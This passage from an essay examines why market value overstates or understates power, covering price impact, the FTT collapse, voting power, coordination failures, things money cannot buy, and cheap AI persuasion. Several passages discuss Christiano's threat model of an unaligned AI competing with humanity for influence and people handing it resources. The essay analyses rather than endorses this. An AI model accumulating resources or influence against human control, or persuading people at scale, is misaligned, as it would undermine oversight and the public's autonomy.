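Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, supported using the Törnqvist index under much more general conditions than before. They found that for producers it equals the mean of two theoretically ideal indices, and they obtained similar results for the cost of living. Such an average can be accurate and still be a poor guide to either index. For a person who moves from spending 90% on A to spending 90% on B, a Törnqvist index calculated directly between the two dates is 0.707, the geometric mean of the true index for her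 earlier tastes, 0.148, and the true index for her later ones, 3.38.

The government can also survey pensioners to find out what they buy, but a group that doesn't yet know its purpose has no relevant purchases to survey. Its present spending on salaries and rent may have nothing in common with what it will eventually want. If it uses the official consumer price index, it assumes that it will want what the average household buys now.

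It could try to be impartial by averaging over the goals it might adopt. Suppose its money has doubled from 100 to 200, and it thinks it is equally likely to want a basket of 90 A and 10 B or one of 10 A and 90 B. The price indices for the two baskets are 0.59 and 4.51. Their average is 2.55, which implies that it has 78% of its former purchasing power. Averaging its real wealth under each goal instead gives 192%, and using the geometric mean of the indices gives 123%. Whether it has gained or lost therefore depends on the method of averaging. To choose a method, it would have to decide how much a gain for one goal makes up for a loss to another, which is part of what it had hoped to postpone.

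## Why large holdings are not worth quantity times price

A market price is what someone pays for the next unit sold. A shareholder with 100 shares in a large company can expect to raise almost exactly 100 times the latest price, because her sale is too small to move it. A shareholder who owns a tenth of the company can't, because the buyers who will pay the latest price want only a small part of her holding, and she must accept less for the rest. Multiplying a large holding by the current price values every unit as if it were the first one sold.

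### How far a sale moves the price

Traders usually split a large sale into many small orders and spread them over hours or days. Researchers have measured how far the price moves between the first order and the last, and they mostly find that the change grows with the square root of the amount sold. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, writes the rule as

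I / σ = c √(Q / V).

Here I is the average percentage change in price, Q is the number of shares sold, V is the number that trade in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (roughly, how far its price moves on a typical day) and c is a constant. For Apple shares, Vasaikar estimates c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias.

Suppose a share costs £50, ten million change hands each day, and the price typically moves by 2% a day. With c at 0.69, selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by about 0.14%, or 7p. Selling four times as many lowers it by twice as much, or 14p. A holder with 100 million shares, worth £5 billion at the current price, would push the price down by about 4.4% if the same rule held for a sale of that size. Her average loss per share would be two-thirds of that, because she sells the early shares before most of the fall, so she would receive about £145 million less than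 £5 billion. With the lower estimate of c, she would lose about half as much.

*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) explains the rule by a shortage of willing buyers and sellers close to the current price. Suppose people will buy k shares at a penny below the current price, 2k at two pence below, 3k at three pence below and so on. In total, they will buy about kx²/2 shares before the price has fallen by x pence, so a seller of Q shares pushes the price down by about √(2Q/k) pence.

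Even a seller who knows nothing bad about the company pays this cost. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) built artificial large orders by shuffling trader identities in Tokyo Stock Exchange data, and found that they had the same effect on prices as real ones. This suggests the effect is largely mechanical. If so, a foundation selling shares to pay for vaccines moves the price about as much as an equal sale by a speculator who expects the company to fail.

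The rule seems to hold in very different markets. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) lists earlier estimates of the exponent, most of them close to one half, and *Market Impact* (2022) cites a study that found the same pattern for Bitcoin. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) says the rule holds only approximately, and for sales that make up a small part of trading and take neither too long nor too short a time. The £5 billion holding equals ten days of trading, so the £145 million figure is an extrapolation. Researchers also disagree about the exact curve. Vasaikar found that a square root fits Apple's prices much better than a logarithm, while *Order flow and price formation* (2021) cites work on a larger set of orders that a double logarithmic formula fit better than a power law.

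The market value of a holding in a heavily traded share may be only a few per cent more than a patient seller could raise. The gap is far larger when the holder owns a large part of the total supply, or when the sale itself changes what buyers believe the asset is worth.

### The FTT token

Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses included FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX issued a token, FTT, that gave holders discounts on trading fees. FTX supported the token's price by spending a third of its trading commissions on buying tokens back and destroying them. On 2 November 2022, *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* (Allison, 2022) described a private document that listed Alameda's assets at the end of June.

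| Entry on Alameda's balance sheet, 30 June 2022 | Value |
|---|---|
| All assets | $14.6 billion |
| "Unlocked FTT" | $3.66 billion |
| "FTT collateral" | $2.16 billion |
| Cash and equivalents | $134 million |
| All liabilities | $8 billion |
| Loans, within liabilities | $7.4 billion |

The two FTT entries add up to $5.82 billion. In November, according to FTX's website, all the FTT in circulation was worth $5.1 billion. The dates differ by four months, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that Alameda's holding was about as large as the market it would have had to sell into. There weren't enough other holders of FTT to buy Alameda's FTT at close to the quoted price.

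On paper, Alameda was worth $6.6 billion after its debts. With FTT removed from both its assets and its liabilities, it would have been worth about $1.1 billion. That is less than the value of its SOL, another cryptocurrency, which Bankman-Fried had invested in early. Alameda halved the value of its locked tokens as a precaution, but its largest FTT entry was for unlocked tokens.

After the article appeared, the rival exchange Binance announced it would sell its own FTT. The Block's *Binance to sell FTX token holdings* reports that Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, called the leaked balance sheet incomplete and offered to buy Binance's tokens. Alameda already had far more FTT than it could sell, but it had a strong reason to stop the price from falling. The offer didn't restore confidence, and FTT lost most of its value. The group, which CoinDesk (2023) put at $32 billion, collapsed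 in nine days.

Price impact was only part of the cause. White's *Annotated* quotes a complaint by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, alleging that many lenders demanded repayment from Alameda around May or June 2022. According to the complaint, Alameda lacked the liquid assets to pay them and used FTX customers' money instead. If this is right, Alameda could not pay its debts from its own funds around the time its balance sheet showed $14.6 billion in assets.

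Even so, a holding that nobody could sell at its quoted price can give its owner power as long as lenders accept it as security. Borrowing against it can be a sensible way to raise money without moving the market. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, one of the companies through which Mark Zuckerberg holds his shares has pledged 12 million of them as security for debt. But if the price falls and lenders want their money back, the borrower must sell when the shares are worth less.

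### When one holder owns almost everything

Money is useful to its holder because other people will give up things for it. Suppose an island has 100 farms, each with a market value of £1 million, and one family owns 99 of them. The family's wealth is £99 million, but the only farm it can buy is the hundredth. Apart from that farm, outsiders have only their labour to sell. If the family wants ships, it can't sell 99 farms to pay for them, because nobody on the island has £99 million. It can order its workers to stop growing wheat and build ships, but the number it gets will depend on the island's timber and the workers' skill.

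The family is still extremely powerful, far more so than the owner of the last farm, but its power comes from directing what it already owns. A budget set describes the last farmer's position much better than the family's, because it is based on the assumption that someone else will sell whatever the buyer can afford.

Adding together many small holdings causes the same problem. If a million people each own £10,000 of shares, each can sell them at close to the market price, provided the others don't sell too. The total of £10 billion is therefore more than they could raise by all selling at once. If a human coalition with 99% of the world's wealth decided to exchange its houses and shares for computer chips, it would have almost nobody to trade with. Its members could agree to build more chip factories, but they couldn't work out from today's prices how many chips they could get by giving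 up a million houses.

The total wealth of the world is an extreme example. Nobody could spend the whole sum, because there would be no one left to buy from, but it can be a reasonable way to compare countries' shares at a given date.

### Water, diamonds and scarcity

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith observed that water is extremely useful but will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has little use but will buy a great deal. Economists of the 1870s, such as William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger, explained that a good's price depends on the value of one more unit of it, not on the value of the good as a whole. People would give up nearly everything for their first few litres of water, but they have so much that one more litre hardly matters. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to somebody who wants it badly.

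Suppose a village would pay £100 for its first barrel of water each day, £50 for the second, £20 for the third, £5 for the fourth, £1 for the fifth and nothing for a sixth. If the sellers compete and charge everyone the same, the price will equal the value of the last barrel.

| Barrels a day | Price of a barrel | Market value of all the water | Value of all the water to the village |
|---|---|---|---|
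| 1 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £50 | £100 | £150 |
| 3 | £20 | £60 | £170 |
| 4 | £5 | £20 | £175 |
| 5 | £1 | £5 | £176 |
| 6 | £0 | £0 | £176 |

With six barrels, the village has all the water it wants, and its water adds nothing to anyone's wealth. If a drought leaves two barrels, the market value of the water rises to £100, even though the village has lost £26 worth of benefit.

In his *Inquiry into the Nature and Origin of Public Wealth* (1804), the Earl of Lauderdale distinguished public wealth, which includes everything people find useful or delightful, from private riches, which include such things only when they are scarce. A man who could make water scarce would increase the total of private riches while making the public poorer. Adam Smith had earlier repeated a report that the Dutch burned part of the spice crop in good years to keep up the price in Europe.

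A single owner really does gain from scarcity. If she has one barrel of water when the village's supply falls from five barrels to two, and the price rises from £1 to £50, she can buy fifty times as much of whatever her neighbours sell. She gains power over them at their expense. But if all the villagers form one coalition and add up their wealth, the total value of their water rises twentyfold, from £5 to £100, even though they have lost three-fifths of it. A coalition that includes most of humanity is much more like the whole village than the single owner, so a rise in its total wealth may mean that things it used to have in plenty have become scarce.

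### Ownership and control

Quantity times price can also understate what a holding is worth. Suppose three people own 49%, 49% and 2% of a company that makes decisions by majority vote. No one has a majority alone, but any two of them do, so the holder of 2% is as useful an ally as either of the others. At the market price, her shares are worth only about 4% as much as either of the larger holdings. Yet either large shareholder might pay several times that price for them, because they would give the buyer complete control.

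The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures voting power of this kind. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. When three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, whoever joins second always completes the majority. Each shareholder joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. If one of the large shareholders buys two percentage points from the other, the split becomes 51%, 47% and 2%, her index rises to 1, and the other two fall to 0.

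The Banzhaf index measures each shareholder's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without her. It also gives one third to each shareholder in the first company, but it can differ from the Shapley–Shubik index. If the votes are 50, 49 and 1 and a motion needs more than half, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest shareholder two-thirds of the power, while the Banzhaf index gives her three-fifths. Both treat voters as equally likely to side with anyone. If the two holders of 49% in the first company are sisters who always vote together, the holder of 2% has no power, but the shareholdings alone would not reveal this.

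Companies can also separate votes from ownership deliberately. Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Meta reports that on 1 April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares and a small number of Class A shares. Together these made up about 13.5% of all shares but gave him 60.8% of the votes. The investment firm BlackRock held about 6.2% of all shares and had 2.8% of the votes. Zuckerberg can decide any simple-majority vote alone, so his Shapley–Shubik index for such votes is 1 and BlackRock's is 0.

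The ballot for Meta's 2026 meeting included a shareholder proposal about this two-class structure. The board opposed it, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. The other shareholders couldn't have passed it without Zuckerberg, even if they had all voted for it.

Zuckerberg can therefore choose the directors of a company that spent about $118 billion in 2025, while only 13.5% of its market value counts towards the holdings under his control. Some of the shares he votes belong to a research organisation, and he has no financial interest in them. For a goal that depends on what Meta does, such as how it develops AI, the value of his shares greatly understates his influence. It is a better guide to what he could do for a goal that is unrelated to Meta and would require him to sell the shares.

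### Groups that cannot act together

The political scientist Keith Dowding argues in *Rational Choice and Political Power* that measuring a group's power requires first counting its members' resources and then finding out how far the members can coordinate, because counting resources they can't use together would overstate what the group can do. For example, in nearly every country, the least wealthy 99.9% of people together own more than the richest 0.1% and have almost all the votes. A count of resources alone would imply that they can get whatever they want from the government.

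The economist Mancur Olson had explained why large groups find this hard. A person has reason to contribute to a common effort if

B × P − C + D > 0,

where B is what she gains if the effort succeeds, P is the chance that her contribution decides the outcome, C is its cost to her and D is the satisfaction she gets from taking part. Suppose clean air would be worth £1,000 to each of a million residents, and a campaign for it needs £50 from each. If the chance that any one contribution proves decisive is 1 in 10,000, B × P is only 10p. Unless they would enjoy taking part, the residents keep their £50 and lose a benefit worth £1 billion in total that would have cost them £50 million. A single factory owner who would lose £10 million from the new rules has no such problem, since his own decision settles whether anyone opposes them.

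Dowding gives the example of Gary, an Indiana steel town that was slower than neighbouring East Chicago to regulate air pollution. He argues that the residents had trouble organising and that U.S. Steel benefited without having to do anything. Dowding calls this luck, because he counts as social power only what people bring about deliberately. Critics can reply that a company which predictably benefits from its neighbours' failure to organise has an advantage that matters just as much. On either view, adding up the residents' money and votes would have been a poor way to predict the outcome.

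The same correction applies to the 99% in Christiano's argument. That wealth is divided among billions of people, along with firms and governments that often oppose one another, while a single AI could use all of its 1% for one purpose. If the humans who follow a joint plan hold only half of all resources, Taylor's theorem guarantees them an expected half, not 99%. This may be too pessimistic, since it treats everyone outside the coalition as an opponent. Most of the other humans would probably not help the AI on purpose, but some might do so by mistake. Christiano worries in particular about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

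He also suggests that lotteries, pooled funds and voting rules can reduce the loss from poor coordination. Pooling helps when a strategy has a minimum size. A person with a billionth of the world's wealth can't copy a project that costs 1% of that wealth, but ten million such people can pay for it together. Members can discourage each other from leaving the cost to others by making their pledges binding only if enough people sign. This removes the risk of paying for a project that fails for lack of contributors, but each person may still hope that others will fill the last places.

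If the members want different projects, they can hold a lottery. A hundred people who have £10,000 each, but who each need £1 million to do anything useful, can pool their money and draw one name to decide how to spend it. Each gives up £10,000 for a 1% chance of carrying out her project. A similar draw can make control proportional to ownership. If the company with shares of 49%, 49% and 2% picked one share at random and let its owner decide, each owner's chance of deciding would equal her percentage of the shares.

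These arrangements have drawbacks. Majority voting over a pooled fund could let 51% of the contributors spend everyone's money, so a minority might insist on a lottery or on dividing the fund in proportion to contributions. A lottery suits people who care only about their chance of achieving something large, but a family that needs its £10,000 for rent would be foolish to enter. Losers would also have no reason to hand over their money after the draw, so everyone who enters needs to pay someone they trust in advance.

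## Legitimacy, trust and other things that money cannot simply buy

A group that pools its money needs a treasurer every member trusts. A large salary will attract embezzlers as well as honest accountants, and it won't help the members tell them apart. Adding up assets at market prices leaves out this kind of trust, along with public office and the consent of the governed.

Money can fail to buy such things because law or custom forbids the sale, because payment spoils what the buyer wanted, or because the buyer also needs something else, such as time, a record of honest dealing or a persuasive cause. The reason matters to someone who has not decided what to use their money for, because a new law can lift a ban on selling offices but cannot make a hired companion a friend.

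### Sales that law or custom forbids

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term "blocked exchanges" for transactions that a society forbids, such as the sale of votes, political offices and criminal verdicts. He also discusses an American Civil War rule that let men drafted into the Union army pay $300 to avoid serving. The rule caused great resentment, and Congress ended it for most men in 1864. Walzer worries that without such bans, people who succeed in the market would dominate every other part of life.

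Some bans are easier to enforce than others. Under a secret ballot, a vote buyer can't check how the seller voted, so the seller can take the money and vote as she likes. The buyer can still pay his opponents' supporters to stay at home, since he can see whether they go to the polls. A ban on bribery may only raise the price. Suppose an official would grant a licence for £10,000 if he faced no risk of punishment. If he faces a one-in-five chance of a £200,000 penalty, he will want about £50,000. A rich applicant can still pay, but the same money buys a fifth as many licences.

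The same fortune gives its owner more power in some legal systems than in others. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia divided the voters in each district into three classes, each paying a third of the direct taxes. Each class chose the same number of electors, so a few rich men could have as much say as thousands of poorer ones. When Prussia abolished the system, a fortune lost much of its direct influence on elections, even if its market value stayed the same. Someone who plans to use a fortune in fifty years would have to guess what the law will stop it from buying by then.

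### Goods that payment changes

In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), the economist Kenneth Arrow describes trust as extremely useful because people who can rely on each other's word save a great deal of trouble. But he thinks it is hard to buy, because someone who has to pay for another person's loyalty already has reason to doubt it. A guard who stays loyal for £1,000 may change sides for £2,000, so his employer still has to worry that her enemies will outbid her.

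Joseph Raz makes a different argument about friendship in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is better than only one of them. Suppose a woman thinks that neither a career in music nor a career in law would be better for her. A law job with slightly higher pay is better than the original law job, but she may still not think it better than music. If the two careers had been equal in value, the higher pay would have made law the better choice.

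Raz argues that friends must regard friendship and money as incommensurable to be friends at all. A man might accept a well-paid job that takes him away from his wife for a month, yet be indignant if a stranger offered him the same sum just to leave her for a month. He only has to refuse to put a price on her company, not believe that it is worth more than any amount of money. On Raz's account, a person who would sell any relationship for enough money is incapable of friendship, however rich she is.

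Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), distinguishes two objections to markets. One is that poor people may sell things only because they are desperate. The other, which he calls corruption, is that buying and selling can degrade a good by treating it in the wrong way. He also notes that a bought kidney works as well as a donated one, whereas a bought friend isn't a real friend and a bought Nobel Prize isn't a real honour. A count of what a fortune can do should therefore include kidneys wherever people sell them, even if someone has strong moral objections to the sale, but leave out friends and honours, because the buyer doesn't get what she wanted.

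In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject the view that selling something corrupts it. They argue that people may sell anything they may give away. In their view, a sale is wrong only if the thing is wrong to have or do even for free, or if there is something wrong with the particular deal, such as fraud. They even defend selling a vote, provided the seller votes in a way that would have been permissible without payment. They also think convention determines what money means. For example, guests at a Chinese wedding give cash in red envelopes, and people don't see this as an attempt to buy the couple's affection.

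This is a good reply to the claim that money always expresses disrespect. Doctors, judges and teachers all work for pay, and people trust many of them. But Arrow's problem doesn't depend on what money expresses. If a treasurer is honest only because she is paid to be, a thief can outbid her employers, whatever the local customs about gifts. Her salary does no harm as long as she has other reasons to be honest. Whether payment weakens those reasons, an effect economists call motivational crowding out, is an empirical question.

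### Fines for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents were late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3 at the time) for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

| Late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
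|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled while the fine was in force and didn't fall when it ended. The researchers repeated the experiment over 18 weeks and described the results in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Lateness again rose after the fine began, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

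Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. Parents may at first have seen a teacher staying late as a favour that they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned the favour into a service that they could buy as often as they liked, and they still saw it as a service when the price fell to zero. Alternatively, parents may not have known what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have refused to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that they had little to fear, and they remembered this after the fine ended. Payment destroys goodwill only in the first explanation, while in the second the centres revealed something that it had helped them to keep unknown. In both, removing the fine couldn't restore the old behaviour.

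A fine doesn't always have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

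All these differences came at once, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The threat of exclusion fits the explanation based on information, since parents in Asnières had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen. The consultation fits the explanation based on goodwill. It also shows that a charge can work alongside a sense of obligation if people understand what it is for.

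### Paying blood donors

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss made the best-known argument that payment can spoil a gift. He compared blood collection in the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors, with that in Britain, which relied on volunteers. He argued that paid donors had a reason to hide illnesses, that paying wasted blood and money, and that a market made people less free to give out of concern for strangers. He cited a Soviet survey in which only 72% of donors said they would continue if payments stopped.

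Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say that Titmuss did not predict that payment would reduce the amount of blood people give, though many later writers credit him with that prediction. *A fair exchange*, an argument for compensating kidney donors, cites a reply by Gary Becker and Richard Posner that paid donation in the United States was producing more blood per head at the time. It also questions whether evidence about blood applies to kidneys, since giving a kidney is a much bigger decision.

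In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson tested the effect of payment by inviting 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, to take the health examination that new donors must pass. Some students got no payment, some got 50 kronor (about $7), and some could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| Students who agreed to the examination | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, with the option to give it to charity |
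|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

The fall from 43% to 33% could easily have occurred by chance. The fall among women was statistically significant, but the researchers hadn't planned to compare men with women, and Niza and colleagues report that studies better able to detect such a difference didn't find it. The charity option is still suggestive. It may have had its effect because a woman who takes $7 can no longer show other people, or herself, that she came to help.

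Rewards had no clear effect on whether people gave blood in the randomised experiments that Niza and colleagues could combine. The odds of giving were 1.22 times as high with a reward, but the margin of error ran from 0.91 to 1.63. If a tenth of people would give without a reward, that range implies that between 9% and 15% would give with one.

A research summary in *Science* by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, which also covered non-randomised studies, was more favourable to payment. According to Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*, it found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward increased blood donations, that more valuable rewards had larger effects, and that none of the 15 kinds with safety data reduced safety. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports a large field experiment in Argentina in which only the more valuable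 rewards brought in more donors, again with no loss of safety.

Evidence from other areas also suggests that crowding out isn't a general rule. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes a review of 19 trials that paid people to stop smoking. Paid participants were more likely to quit while the payments lasted, and did no worse than unpaid participants after the payments ended.

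A hospital with enough money can probably buy more blood. It can't buy an unpaid donation, but a patient who needs a transfusion doesn't need the blood to be a gift. Money is a poor substitute mainly when the buyer wants the motive as well as the act. An employer wants her treasurer to stay honest even when nobody is watching or someone else offers more, so the treasurer's motives are part of what she wants.

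### What campaign money buys

Election candidates can legally spend money on advertising, staff and travel without necessarily making the result illegitimate. But they also need policies that voters like and some ability to persuade people. Better-funded candidates usually do well, though perhaps only because donors give to candidates who were likely to win anyway.

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, dealt with this problem by looking at elections to the US House of Representatives in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. A simple version of the idea is

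vote share = appeal of the candidates + b × spending + other influences,

where b is the effect of spending. If the candidates' appeal stays the same, subtracting the first election from the second removes it:

change in vote share = b × change in spending + change in other influences.

Levitt concluded that campaign spending had an extremely small effect on the vote, whoever did the spending. His estimates for challengers were about a tenth as large as earlier ones. Comparing different candidates can exaggerate the effect of money, because stronger candidates may also spend more. Suppose a weak challenger spends $100,000 and wins 35% of the vote, while a strong one in another district spends $500,000 and wins 45%. The comparison suggests that $400,000 buys ten percentage points. But if the weak challenger spends $500,000 in a rematch and wins 36%, the extra money seems to have bought only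 one point.

The method can't remove every source of bias. A scandal between the two elections might bring a challenger both money and votes, making spending look more effective than it is. An incumbent who senses she is losing support might raise more money in response, making spending look less effective. *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* instead uses instrumental variables, which are factors that change how much candidates spend without otherwise affecting the vote. It finds that in an average Senate race the incumbent's spending advantage adds 6% to her vote share, enough to decide many elections.

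Experiments avoid these problems by assigning campaign material in advance. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, summarises several by the political scientist Alan Gerber on campaign mail. Mail from incumbents had no effect on their vote share in general elections. In a congressional primary, where voters can't rely on party labels, it raised the incumbent's margin by an average of 2.7% in the wards that received it. Spending by challengers was effective, perhaps because voters knew less about them.

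Money may also affect who decides to run. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending. In the 26 states where the ruling removed limits on spending in state elections, Harvey (2020) found that Republicans' vote shares rose and more Republicans stood for office. Levitt's method can't detect this effect because it starts with two candidates who have already decided to run. An extra $100,000 may do little for either of them, even though removing spending limits for everyone changes which candidates voters can choose from.

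*Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, argues that if campaign contributions bought government policy, companies would give far more than they do, since a favourable law can be worth vastly more than the contributions of the firms that want it. According to the paper, most contributions come from individuals who enjoy taking part in politics, and legislators' votes depend much more on their own beliefs, their party and their constituents. Low spending could also mean that influence is cheap because politicians compete for donors. The paper therefore relies heavily on studies of legislators' votes, most of which find little sign that contributions changed them.

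A billionaire with no cause that voters like may therefore gain very little by spending on an election, while the same sum could decide the election for an unknown candidate whose cause voters would like. A group that hasn't yet chosen its cause can't know which position it will be in.

### A parliament with obscure rules

Even when money helps win seats, how much power a seat gives may depend on what its holder wants. Christiano gives the example of a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour some values over others. Suppose it has 100 members and passes laws by majority vote, but one rule lets any 34 members delay a bill until it expires. Two parties have 34 seats each and spent the same amount to win them. The party that wants to keep the laws as they are can get everything it wants, while the party that wants to change them can't pass a law without allies.

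This differs from Wei Dai's point, in the discussion under Christiano's post, that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. The party of reform may understand the rule perfectly and can even use the rule itself, but delaying bills doesn't help it pass any. It could spend money on winning 33 more seats, which would leave everyone else with too few to delay a bill, or on abolishing the rule. Either way, it would need more resources than its rival to be equally effective.

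For the same reason, the 34 seats are poor evidence of what Christiano calls flexible influence. An undecided group holding them would be very powerful if it decided to oppose change but fairly weak if it decided to favour it. A human group could copy an unaligned AI's investments in factories or land, but if the AI had an advantage because its aims happened to fit the rules of some powerful institution, a human group with different aims could not get the same advantage by copying it.

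### Legitimacy and bought endorsements

A government has legitimacy, in the sense associated with the sociologist Max Weber, when the people it governs believe it has the right to rule. Suppose a country has a million taxpayers and spends £1,000 to collect from each one who won't pay willingly. If 5% refuse, enforcement costs £50 million a year. If half refuse because they regard the government as a usurper, it costs £500 million. A ruler who loses her legitimacy can hire more tax inspectors and police, but they may also doubt her right to rule and refuse to carry out her orders.

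People often judge an authority by who endorses it. Election observers who certify a result give the losing side a reason to accept it. Suppose half of all elections are fair, and that observers who take no bribes approve 90% of the fair ones and 10% of the rigged ones. An election they approve has a 90% chance of being fair. Now suppose half of all observer teams take bribes to approve any election. Together, the teams approve 95% of fair elections and 55% of rigged ones, so an approved election has only a 63% chance of being fair. If every team takes bribes, the public learns nothing from approval, and the chance is back to 50%.

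A secret bribe can still work, because people go on believing that an endorsement means what it used to. The buyer is then using up a reputation that others built, and risks losing it if the payment becomes known. Paying observers a salary needn't cause this harm, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what they report.

Payment can also reduce people's willingness to accept a decision. Mellström and Johannesson describe a survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee about a proposed nuclear waste store. People were less willing to accept the store in their community if they were offered compensation, and the amount offered made no significant difference. One explanation is that they had seen accepting it as a civic duty, but with compensation it seemed like taking a bribe. They may also have taken the offer as a sign that the store was dangerous. The offers were made only in a questionnaire,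 so real payments might have had a different effect.

In *On the Concept of Influence* (1963), the sociologist Talcott Parsons gives a general account of why money and influence are hard to convert into one another. He treats both as symbols that people accept without demanding what they stand for. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she can spend it elsewhere, and a patient accepts a doctor's advice without asking to see the research behind it. But paying someone changes what she will get, while influencing her changes what she thinks she ought to do. A patient who takes a pill because her doctor said it would help will probably keep taking it at home, but one who is paid £10 to take it may stop once the payments end.

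Influence can also lose value through overuse, which Parsons compares to inflation. If a respected scientist signs a petition every week, each signature will count for less. People can use money to gain influence, and influence to raise money, but there is no market exchange rate between the two. Parsons recognised that influence is much harder to measure than money, so the comparison is of limited use to someone who wants to quantify influence.

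### How money can help to earn trust

Wealth can help a group gain trust, even though trust is hard to buy directly. A rich group can found a hospital or a newspaper and run it honestly until people rely on it. Many trusted institutions began with a large gift from someone the public had no particular reason to trust.

Suppose people think that a new foundation has a one-in-ten chance of being honest. If it is dishonest, they have a 20% chance of finding out in any year. After n years without a scandal, the probability that it is honest is

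0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ).

The probability that the foundation is honest is about 51% after ten years without a scandal and 91% after twenty. Doubling its endowment doesn't change these figures, but spending some of its money on independent auditors and open accounts could. If these raise the yearly chance of exposing a dishonest foundation to 50%, the probability of honesty passes 90% after seven years without a scandal. Money can shorten the wait, but the foundation still has to behave well while people watch.

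A group that wants trust quickly might buy an institution people already trust. This works for a well-known brand of soap, since customers care mostly about the soap. It works less well for a newspaper whose readers valued its independence, because the sale gives them a reason to reconsider whether they trust it. The new owner can reassure them by giving up control over what the paper prints, but then she can't use the paper for whatever purpose she later chooses.

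People or groups who have money but have not decided how to use it can build a record while they wait, but a record usually earns trust for a particular kind of work. A foundation that has spent twenty years treating malaria fairly and openly may have earned trust that carries over to other diseases. That trust would help it less if it proposed rewriting the constitution. A general reputation for keeping promises is useful for a wider range of aims, and a group can begin to earn it before choosing its own.

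### Cheaper persuasion

Technology also changes what money can buy. Until recently, a campaign that wanted long, individual conversations with millions of people had to recruit and train people to hold them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do this work better. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations, they compared AI systems with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

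In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Extra agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
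| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (second experiment) | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Before the second experiment, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. Among people who at first opposed the view, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

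The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

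Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation, the median in the first experiment, would cost about £33. An AI that writes six replies of 294 words produces about 2,400 tokens, which would cost about six cents at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. Even if unseen reasoning multiplied that cost by ten, it would be under a dollar. A group with money but few skilled supporters can now buy persuasion that it couldn't before. This weakens one traditional limit on wealth, but persuasion is a contest good, so a rival's spending may cancel the gain.

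These results may also not hold outside a study. The conversations were by text, the participants had agreed to take part, and the ratings came right after the discussion. An ordinary voter can close the window, and she may hear from the other side's AI an hour later.

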